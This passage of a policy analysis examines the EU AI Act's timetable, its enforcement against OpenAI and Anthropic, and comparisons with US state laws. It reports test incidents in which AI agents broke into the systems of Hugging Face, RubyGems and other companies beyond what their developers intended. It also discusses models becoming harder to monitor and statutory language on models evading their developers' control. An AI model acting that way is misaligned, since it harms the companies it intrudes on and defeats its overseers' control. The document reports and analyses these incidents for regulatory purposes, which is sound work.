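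However, some protections for rights applied before or alongside the rules on catastrophic risk. The first rules to apply were the eight prohibitions, most of which protect people against surveillance, manipulation or unfair treatment. Article 55 also covers systemic risks to fundamental rights. When enforcement began, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four specified risks among those that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026).

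### Why one date moved and the other did not

**Missing standards and authorities.** The official explanation, given in the recitals, is that European standards bodies were late with the technical specifications for high-risk systems, and member states were late in setting up authorities and conformity assessment. Companies would have faced higher costs than planned. The general-purpose rules needed less preparation. One authority supervises them, and the Code, though late, was ready before they applied.

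The explanation is convincing for a company that builds hiring tools, which would have had to prove that its product was "appropriately" accurate with no agreed way to measure accuracy. General-purpose models had no harmonised standard either, but the Commission had an expert group write a code to fill the gap. The lawmakers concede that common specifications and other guidance for high-risk systems were also late. Companies building those systems therefore had no accepted method of compliance, and EU institutions were partly responsible for that.

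The case for delay is weaker still for the fundamental rights impact assessment, because a public hospital does not need a technical standard to write down whom its hiring software affects and how a rejected applicant can complain. The best counterargument is that the hospital has to take account of the provider's instructions, and the provider's duty to write them was also delayed. Lawmakers could still have started with the parts that do not depend on the provider.

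The high-risk rules may have been postponed because they cover many more organisations than the Code's safety chapter. The Code's drafters had 5 to 15 providers in mind for that chapter, while the high-risk rules reach businesses and public bodies in every member state, and most EU companies are small or medium-sized. A deadline is easier to keep for a dozen large developers than for thousands of firms and 27 national administrations. The Omnibus supports this explanation, since much of it consists of simpler forms, lower fines and other relief for smaller companies.

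Lobbying probably helped put a delay on the agenda, given the complaints about burdens and the request from Mistral and others, but it explains less about which rules were postponed. The companies had asked to delay the whole Act, and Meta had attacked the Code in particular, yet the duties for models stayed on schedule. Signs of industry influence are clearer in the treatment of regulated products. After the dispute about Annex I, lawmakers took machinery largely out of the Act and had the Commission write matching safety requirements under machinery law.

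Pressure from the United States does not explain the difference well. Most developers of the most advanced models are American, so a concession to Washington or to American companies would most naturally have delayed Article 55. Lawmakers instead delayed rules that also burden European manufacturers, employers and public bodies, and kept the ones that Help Net Security expected to strain relations with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to simplify its digital laws in general, but the choice of dates is not evidence that it did.

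Concern about advanced models was present by August 2026, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, said that such models "create risks on an entirely new scale". That concern could help explain why nobody reopened Article 55, but not why the duties came first, because lawmakers had fixed that order in 2024. Lawmakers also acted quickly on a rights harm once it became visible, with the ban on intimate images.

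Missing standards and the number of firms explain most of what happened. The dates give little evidence that the other factors mattered.

### Whether catastrophe provisions displaced rights provisions

If a biased tool rejects an applicant in early 2027, its provider will have had no duty under the Act to look for the bias. The applicant can still rely on anti-discrimination and data-protection law, but only if she suspects discrimination. The postponement therefore reduces her protection, although the lawmakers maintain that the Omnibus simplifies compliance "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. Their claim is true of most of the requirements on paper, but the postponement affects exactly the kind of protection that rights organisations had sought since 2021. In November 2026 civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement,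 according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The strongest argument for the delay is that rules without standards or functioning authorities might have protected her no better. Companies would have interpreted the rules differently, and in some countries nobody would have checked whether they complied. This justifies a delay if the EU uses the time to finish the preparations. The lawmakers told the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, but set no penalty for failing to do so.

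On the available evidence, the catastrophe and rights provisions had different timetables because they depended on different preparations. This does not show that one set displaced the other. If the catastrophe provisions had displaced the rights provisions, one would expect signs of a trade, such as negotiators giving up the high-risk dates to keep Article 55, or the AI Office moving staff from one task to the other. The recitals explain the postponement without mentioning systemic risk. The standards for hiring tools would presumably have been just as late even without rules for general-purpose models.

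In March 2025 the Code's drafters took discrimination off their main list of risks, partly because they thought other laws dealt with it better, including the Act's own rules for AI systems. Eight months later the Commission proposed postponing those rules. The drafters could not have relied on this delay, and the Omnibus negotiators were not responsible for the Code. But as a result, if a general-purpose model ranks women lower in dozens of hiring tools before December 2027, the Code lets the model's developer leave the problem to high-risk rules that do not yet apply.

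## Enforcement and the loss-of-control incidents, July to December 2026

In July 2026, days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes two further cases. In May an OpenAI test reached RubyGems, a public collection of software packages, and in September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test. None of the developers had meant its models to reach these systems.

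The incidents fit the Code's definition of loss of control, because the testers could no longer reliably direct the models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page calls them "incidents of loss of control of models". A scientific panel backed by the United Nations took a similar view of the Hugging Face case. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control, and that all three had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. These conditions correspond closely to the propensities, capabilities and affordances that companies are meant to examine under the Code.

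The break-ins were far smaller than the chain reactions that Recital 110 describes, but they were a real case of a related kind, and the AI Office had to decide how to respond. In 2019 the Commission's expert group had remarked that many people thought such long-term dangers unrealistic.

### From voluntary briefings to formal questions

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before the incidents became public. The AI Office depended on such voluntary briefings until 2 August, when it gained the power to demand information. It also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

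The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

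Reports also differ on who received the requests, partly because the AI Office asked about two subjects. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside evaluators and monitoring after release. It also contacted companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. It asked them to supply a summary and explain how they complied with copyright law. Mondaq applies the often-quoted figure of more than 30 companies only to those without summaries, while Borak applies it to all recipients. The Commission named no recipients at first, but on 9 October Henna Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

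The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead. According to Mondaq, a provider does not have to answer a simple request about an AI system. But a provider of a general-purpose model risks a fine if it ignores a request under Article 91.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October the Office's Scientific Panel held a special meeting about the incidents. The panel also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and "monitorability", people's ability to follow what a model is doing.

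On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes. Virkkunen said in Lisbon a few days later that the Office was asking because it had no overall picture of the incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The companies had reported incidents, but the Office had learned of some cases from the press. By late September, Soares writes, the Commission had also admitted that OpenAI never submitted the report that the Act required on the RubyGems incident.

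Several outlets called this an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) used the word in October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said Virkkunen had confirmed an investigation of both companies in a speech in Dublin, but Constantin notes that Virkkunen named no company there. The word is fair in its everyday sense, but the Commission had not yet reached the stage where it can impose a fine.

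The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the procedure. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can use powers such as requesting information or evaluating a model. Once it opens proceedings, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it decides on a fine. In urgent cases it can order interim measures even before opening proceedings, if there is prima facie evidence of a breach.

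Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission could still open investigations, and on 24 November Uuk said it was gathering information. Any fine would be capped at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, not the 7% in Reuters' report on the July talks.

### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

The companies were testing their models when the incidents happened, and the Act's duties normally depend on placing a model on the market. Article 2(8) also expressly exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service.

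The Commission has given different accounts of when the Act applies. It told Soares that the systemic-risk duties apply throughout a model's life cycle, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". (Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training.) Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told the news agency AFP, whose report appeared in The New Indian Express, that the Commission could enforce the law against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. An unnamed official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would become applicable if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

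The official's statement conflicts with the life-cycle position, because a duty that starts with pre-training must already apply during testing. Regnier's version may reconcile the two, because it allows for developers to have duties throughout while the Commission intervenes only when something has gone wrong in the EU.

The life-cycle position has considerable support in the Act. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model before first placing it on the market. The duty to notify the Commission about the compute threshold usually arises before training ends. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 start the life cycle at the large pre-training run. The signatories of the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should take measures "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release.

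A company could accept nearly all of this and still deny that it had broken the law. A toy maker has to test its products before selling them, but if it scraps a toy at the design stage, no authority asks for the results. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to give the AI Office evaluations and risk assessments only for models it released. The notification duty is harder to explain this way, because it arises before anyone knows whether the developer will release the model. The guidelines and the Code help the Commission less than that duty does, because neither can extend the Act.

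The claim that an escape makes the Act applicable is weaker. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and nobody supplied a model to Hugging Face. The definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the EU market, but it describes the risks a provider must assess and does not determine which models the Act covers. Lawmakers extended the Act to foreign companies when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, but wrote no equivalent rule for models.

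Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but an unintended break-in hardly fits that term, even though an agent inside another company's network is outside the laboratory. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, run to gather data.

The escape theory also fits poorly with Article 55, which is supposed to make developers look for dangers in advance. If OpenAI's duties began only when its agents escaped, it could not have breached them by failing to prepare for the escape.

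Some lawyers disagree and say the Act covers only models already on the market. Four MEPs, including Brando Benifei, the Parliament's co-rapporteur on the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They were arguing for AI liability rules that the EU had shelved, which gave them a reason to describe the gap as wide. The Commission likewise has a reason to call its rules "fully fit for purpose". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was more cautious, telling Soares that there was no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models in testing, because the Act is "product legislation" that depends on concepts such as placing on the market.

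The lawyers and the MEPs have their strongest case when nobody outside the company has ever used the model. Article 2(8), which exempts only work before release, is binding and specific, whereas much of the life-cycle language comes from recitals, guidelines and a voluntary code. However, once a company has placed a model on the EU market, later tests of that model are not exempt.

This could matter in the Hugging Face case. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models that escaped was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, the Commission can examine how the company evaluated and secured it without winning the argument about unreleased models.

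### Models that never leave the company

Andrš notes in Lawfare, an American legal publication, that OpenAI's technical report on the incident found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". She warns that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope. She considers this especially important for recursive self-improvement, since much of that work would take place inside the companies.

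Recital 97 offers the best support for covering models that a developer uses only internally. It says that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but the next sentence says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Together, these sentences suggest that a developer cannot avoid Article 55 by keeping a model with systemic risk to itself. The Commission's guidelines support this reading, because they count a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it internally in a process essential to a product it sells.

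Suppose the company that makes Heron builds a stronger model that it never sells but uses to write the training code for the models it does sell. The internal model is then arguably essential to the company's products. The company would reply that Article 2(8) exempts this as development activity. That reply is only partly convincing, because the company is developing the models it sells but merely using the internal one.

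The Act's territorial scope is a bigger obstacle for the Commission. The rules for general-purpose models cover providers that place models on the EU market. A company's own use of AI can count as "putting into service", but the Act applies that term to AI systems, not models, and only to use within the EU. If the company runs its internal model only in California, the case for covering it rests almost entirely on Recital 97, which is not binding.

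The Commission might get around this by looking at how the company trained the internal model. Under the guidelines, versions that a developer builds from one large pre-training run count as one model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a model it sells, the Commission could argue that Article 55 covers both. The argument would fail for a model from a new run, and a developer would normally use a new run to produce a new generation.

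On balance, the Commission has a strong case when a company tests a model that is already on the EU market, and a reasonable one when the company later releases the model it was testing. Its case is weak when the company never releases the model, even though loss of control could be most dangerous in that situation.

For now the Commission can avoid the question of the legal status of the models in the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers of released models, so the Commission can ask what they have changed since the incidents. It would have to successfully defend its view of that status if it fined a company over the test itself or over a missing incident report. It has already taken a position by saying that the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident.

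A company fined for the summer's events would also argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before it had the power to impose fines. The duties had applied since August 2025, but the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened before the Commission gained that power. The Commission would avoid this objection if it acted against safeguards that were still inadequate in the autumn. Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad interpretation to lead to the first legal clashes with the companies, and only the Court of Justice could give a final ruling.

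Even a victory in court might not prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, regards restrictions on a model's sale as one of the Act's strongest tools, but he told Soares that a provider can say it has shut one model down and is using another. A sales ban also doesn't stop a company from testing. Pandit suggests that regulators specify the safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has solved the problem. He also suggests that they check whether signatories are keeping their commitments under the Code, including the promise to reassess risks after a serious incident.

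Victims can use other laws, including those on cybersecurity and data protection. Gori mentions the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether it is enough for a company whose agent escaped to say that it did not want this to happen, or whether somebody should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

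### How much the AI Office can check

In June 2026, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan reports that the unit evaluating models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began. AFP later put the whole Office at around 125, so the sources may be counting different groups of staff.

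Pour Demain, a non-profit that works on AI policy, judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be four times the number who worked on safety in June, if the two figures cover the same kind of work. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so its estimate is not neutral, but Benifei and Pandit also say that the Office needs more people and technical expertise.

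The Office's difficulty getting access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack and defence abilities, shows how much it relied on voluntary cooperation before August. By May 2026 the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access. OpenAI had meanwhile offered access to its own GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, and Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The New Indian Express reports that the EU needed months to test the model because of US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again.

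Under the implementing act, the Commission can now demand access to a model's source code, parameters and the infrastructure it runs on, including every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. But a Commission order does not lift a US export restriction. A company subject to both would have to breach one of them, persuade the US government to grant an exception, or withdraw the model from the EU.

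The Office also depends on what companies choose to tell it. In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA complained in an open letter to the European Council that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Two MEPs and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. According to Uuk, the signatories want the EU to be able to verify a provider's claims, such as those about its compute use or test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

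Their argument applies even if the companies are honest, because a company cannot declare an incident it has not noticed. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that AI companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. More staff and better access would not be enough if the Commission were unwilling to use its powers. The EU official quoted in The New Indian Express admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends so much on their technology.

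### Who advises the AI Office

The Commission appointed two advisory bodies in June 2026, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Panel has 60 independent experts and focuses on general-purpose models. The Forum has members from industry, civil society and academia, and covers the Act more widely.

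National governments had insisted on quotas for the Panel. Each member state would have at least one expert, and 80% of the members had to come from the EU or four associated countries (Zenner, 2025, *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*). Zenner, an adviser to a German MEP, feared the Panel would become another group of generalists and wanted people with direct experience of finding dangerous capabilities in advanced models.

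He largely got what he asked for, at least in the choice of chair and vice-chair. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a Cambridge researcher known for his work on global catastrophic risk. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the open letter. The members include Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped write the Code's safety chapter, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research. Others, such as Michèle Finck and Judith Simon, specialise in law or ethics.

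The Code's drafters are useful on the Panel because they know what they meant by its requirements and can recognise a weak evaluation. But some of the people who chose the four specified risks now advise on enforcement, and an AI Office that relies on them could easily give less attention to the rights risks that the Code left to companies' judgement.

On 16 November the Advisory Forum's members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation, as co-chair for non-commercial interests, alongside Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata for commercial ones. Lázaro Cabrera's organisation had objected in 2025 when the Code's drafters made the assessment of rights risks optional. The Forum has less formal influence over model providers than the Panel, which can issue qualified alerts. But the Forum is considering whether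 to advise on AI agents, so a rights organisation may help shape the EU's response to agents as well.

The AI Office is also preparing for the postponed rights rules. With help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, it has drafted the template that organisations will have to use for their fundamental rights impact assessments. The Commission is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 and has asked organisations to volunteer to test it.

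## Comparison with AI laws built on a single purpose

The AI Act's history alone cannot show the effect of combining rules on catastrophic risk with protections for rights, because nobody knows what the EU would have done in a separate law on advanced models. Several American states have passed laws only on catastrophic risk, while Colorado and the Council of Europe have dealt only with rights. If a weakness of the AI Act also appears in one of those laws, combining the two purposes is unlikely to be its main cause.

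### Supporting one law for different reasons

Shortly before the Commission proposed the AI Act, *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommended that researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more advanced AI agree on laws even if they disagree about why they want them. While working on the paper, Stix coordinated the Commission's expert group, whose members had failed to agree about long-term risk.

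The paper borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, the parties support a practical measure and set aside their different reasons for it, because the measure is urgent and they are unlikely to settle the deeper dispute soon. Rules against AI-generated disinformation are one example. One group might support them because they would protect the next election, and the other because a misinformed society would cope badly with more dangerous AI.

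The paper supports this advice with two historical examples. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty, whereas nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, which may have reduced their influence. Because these examples were selected to illustrate the advice, they show that cooperation can work but not how often it does. Rights organisations and catastrophic-risk organisations acted much as the paper advised between 2021 and 2023, when both asked for duties on model developers.

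Stix and Maas also write that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, because the parties never established where their agreement ended. The parties can also settle on a principle so vague that it leads to no action. Stix and Maas give the example of a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI, which they contrast with a concrete certification scheme with named safety tests. In the EU's agreement, Article 55 contains definite duties, such as reporting incidents, but lawmakers left "systemic risk" so open that the old disagreement returned when experts drafted the Code.

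A critic could argue that cooperation dilutes each group's aim. Groups that share a law also share its definitions, its regulator's staff and the attention of politicians. Catastrophic-risk organisations might end up with duties that depend on effects on the EU market, and rights organisations might see their concerns mentioned only in a list of examples. If the critic is right, laws with one purpose should serve that purpose better than laws with several.

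### Laws aimed at catastrophe

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions before training, including making sure they could shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. One of his objections was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument against the EU's model rules ten months earlier.

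California's second attempt, SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they deal with catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks.

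New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed the final version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The thresholds now match California's, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists provisions removed from the bill before it became law, including outside audits, whistleblower protections and higher fines. The law applies from 1 January 2027. In November the state opened its registration portal and the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

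Illinois moved fastest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), or SB 315, took shape in an amendment of 19 May 2026 that replaced the whole text of an older bill. Legislators adopted it ten days later, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring an annual independent audit. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and may not be paid according to the result. However, the audit checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, and the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

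The text that the Illinois General Assembly adopted defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The binding text therefore includes loss of control, which the AI Act mentions only in a recital. The definition does not cover a model that ranks women's CVs lower, however many employers use it.

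### Rights laws without catastrophe provisions

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 dealt with discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. For a CV-screening tool, both the developer and the employer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the employer would have had to assess the tool's effects every year.

The law never took effect in that form. Colorado first moved its starting date from February to June 2026. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) attributes the delay to business pressure. But Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced the law, also called it "really problematic" and had joined the governor in asking for a delay until 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025).

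xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department intervened on its side. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* describes a court order as blocking enforcement, though Weiser had agreed to its terms. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. It omits the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessment, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). From January 2027, a rejected applicant should receive a plain explanation of the software's role within 30 days, and she can ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable. She will learn more than before, but the statute no longer makes anyone look for bias before it affects her.

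Even this version may start late. When Colorado adopted detailed rules in November, xAI got 28 days to ask the court to block the law. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that Weiser cannot enforce the law until two weeks after the court rules on that request.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed it. The convention requires governments to assess and manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and lets each government choose how to address risks from other companies. No provision specifically addresses catastrophes, though a catastrophe would violate the right to life. The convention needs five ratifications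 to take effect, including three by Council of Europe members, and had not taken effect by June 2026.

| | EU rules for models with systemic risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP; fuller duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters | AI used by or for public authorities |
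| Internal use of models | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Only use in such decisions | Authorities' own use; most research exempt |
| Harms that count | Health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California | Discrimination | Harm to human rights, democracy, rule of law |
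| Who must verify | Provider; usually outside evaluators under the Code | Developer | Developer | Outside auditor from 2028 | Employer or other user, through yearly assessments | National governments |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $20,000 per violation | None for companies |
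| Proposal to application | 51 months; 22 from the first proposal for tiers | About 12 months | Over 18 months | 7 months; 19 for framework and audits | Never applied; replacement due after 33 months | Not in force by June 2026 |
| Later delays or cuts | None to Article 55 | None known | Audits and whistleblower rules removed before final version | None so far | Delayed, then replaced | Dependent on ratifications |

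### Models before release

The state laws largely avoid the EU's dispute over models in testing, because their main duties do not depend on placing a model on the market. In Illinois, a "frontier developer" is anyone who trains or starts training a sufficiently large model. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that such a model will get around human oversight. From 2028, it must normally send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months.

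If the company that makes Heron used a stronger model only in-house to write training code, the Illinois law would require it to manage the risk, but the Commission would have a weak case for requiring the same under Article 55.

The state laws can fail to cover dangerous events that cause no physical injury. Under the Illinois definition, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception that undermines the developer's controls also counts, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's network and copied its files, the incident would probably not qualify on either ground. The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks, whether or not anyone is injured. The same event could therefore be reportable in the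 EU if the Commission is right that the Act applies during testing.

The state laws also cover fewer models. The 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, for example, is above the EU threshold but below the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A company with revenue under $500 million that trained a model above that threshold would have to report incidents but would not need a framework or an audit.

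The EU's difficulty in regulating unreleased models comes mainly from product law. American states have a general power to protect health and safety, whereas the AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power over the internal market. A separate EU law on catastrophic risk with the same legal basis would also have needed a connection to the market. Laws that protect rights can apply before a system is sold. For example, the Council of Europe's convention exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights.

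The EU had other legal powers it could have considered. It already uses its environmental powers to regulate laboratory work with genetically modified microorganisms, even if they are never sold. It is uncertain whether those powers could support rules for AI models, and lawmakers had little time to find out because they added the rules to a bill already under negotiation. Adding them to the AI Act was therefore partly responsible for the problem, because the new rules took on the Act's legal basis and research exemption.

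### Surviving political pressure

Colorado's AI law had no catastrophe provisions, but the state still cut the law's rights rules. This makes it less likely that catastrophe provisions caused the delay of the EU's high-risk rules. Colorado and the EU had both regulated many employers, lenders and public bodies, and officials in both places said preparations needed more time. This similarity supports the view that the breadth of the rules and the work they required made them vulnerable to cuts and delay.

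Narrower protections for individuals have done better than Colorado's Act, so opposition to the Act was not opposition to every protection against everyday harm. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* describes a separate group of state laws on particular uses of AI, such as companion chatbots and deepfakes. In October 2026, New York adopted one to protect minors from harmful chatbots. The EU law that postponed the high-risk rules also banned systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

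The catastrophe laws cover only a few large developers, and since SB 1047 they have fared better. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the Illinois bill as broadly bipartisan. Federal pressure affected New York as well as Colorado. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, said in a statement reprinted as EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* that the act's supporters had defeated attempts by Trump and the industry to stop it. Hochul is considering an extension that would require emergency shut-off mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

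Part of the explanation is that these laws require less. Developers must publish, implement and report, but they can decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and the fines are small. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the highest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois. SB 1047, which would have required more than SB 53, did not become law.

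Being part of a broader bill may have helped the EU's catastrophe provisions. By December 2023, governments and the Parliament had worked on the bill for more than two years, so the three governments that opposed binding duties could not easily block the model rules without endangering the rest of it. Newsom could veto SB 1047 without losing anything else. But no single EU official has a governor's veto, and most of the companies the EU was about to regulate were foreign. These differences alone could explain the outcome.

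### How much the comparison can establish

American developers of advanced models are important to California's economy, whereas the EU has few of its own, so the same duty is politically easier to impose in Brussels than in Sacramento. American courts may also strike down rules for reasons that do not arise in the EU. In the Colorado case, the Justice Department argued that the required disclosures were compelled speech and that the rules against discrimination imposed unlawful duties based on race and sex. Colorado is only one case, and its special difficulties make it a weak guide to rights laws in general.

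The three catastrophe laws are also not independent cases. Hochul described her law as building on California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three "substantially harmonized". The EU may have influenced them as well. Illinois defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks", which closely follows the European Parliament's wording of June 2023. The EU's use of a compute threshold, in turn, probably came from American and British work. Features that the EU and American laws share may therefore reflect copying more than the laws' purposes.

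With those limits, the Act's combination of purposes best explains the breadth of "systemic risk". The negotiators needed a term that would cover discrimination as well as weapons, while state drafters concerned with one danger could set a minimum number of deaths. An Illinois official never has to decide whether biased hiring tools count as a covered risk, but the EU argued for months over its Code and reached only a partial answer. The worry about dilution is justified on this point. But the broader definition can also cover serious harm that would never reach 50 deaths, and it gives rights organisations at least an argument that the developer of a biased model must act.

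The EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model comes more from product law, where withdrawal is a standard remedy, than from the AI Act's combination of rights protections and catastrophic-risk rules. The Illinois Act relies on civil penalties and gives officials no comparable power to withdraw a model that proves dangerous.

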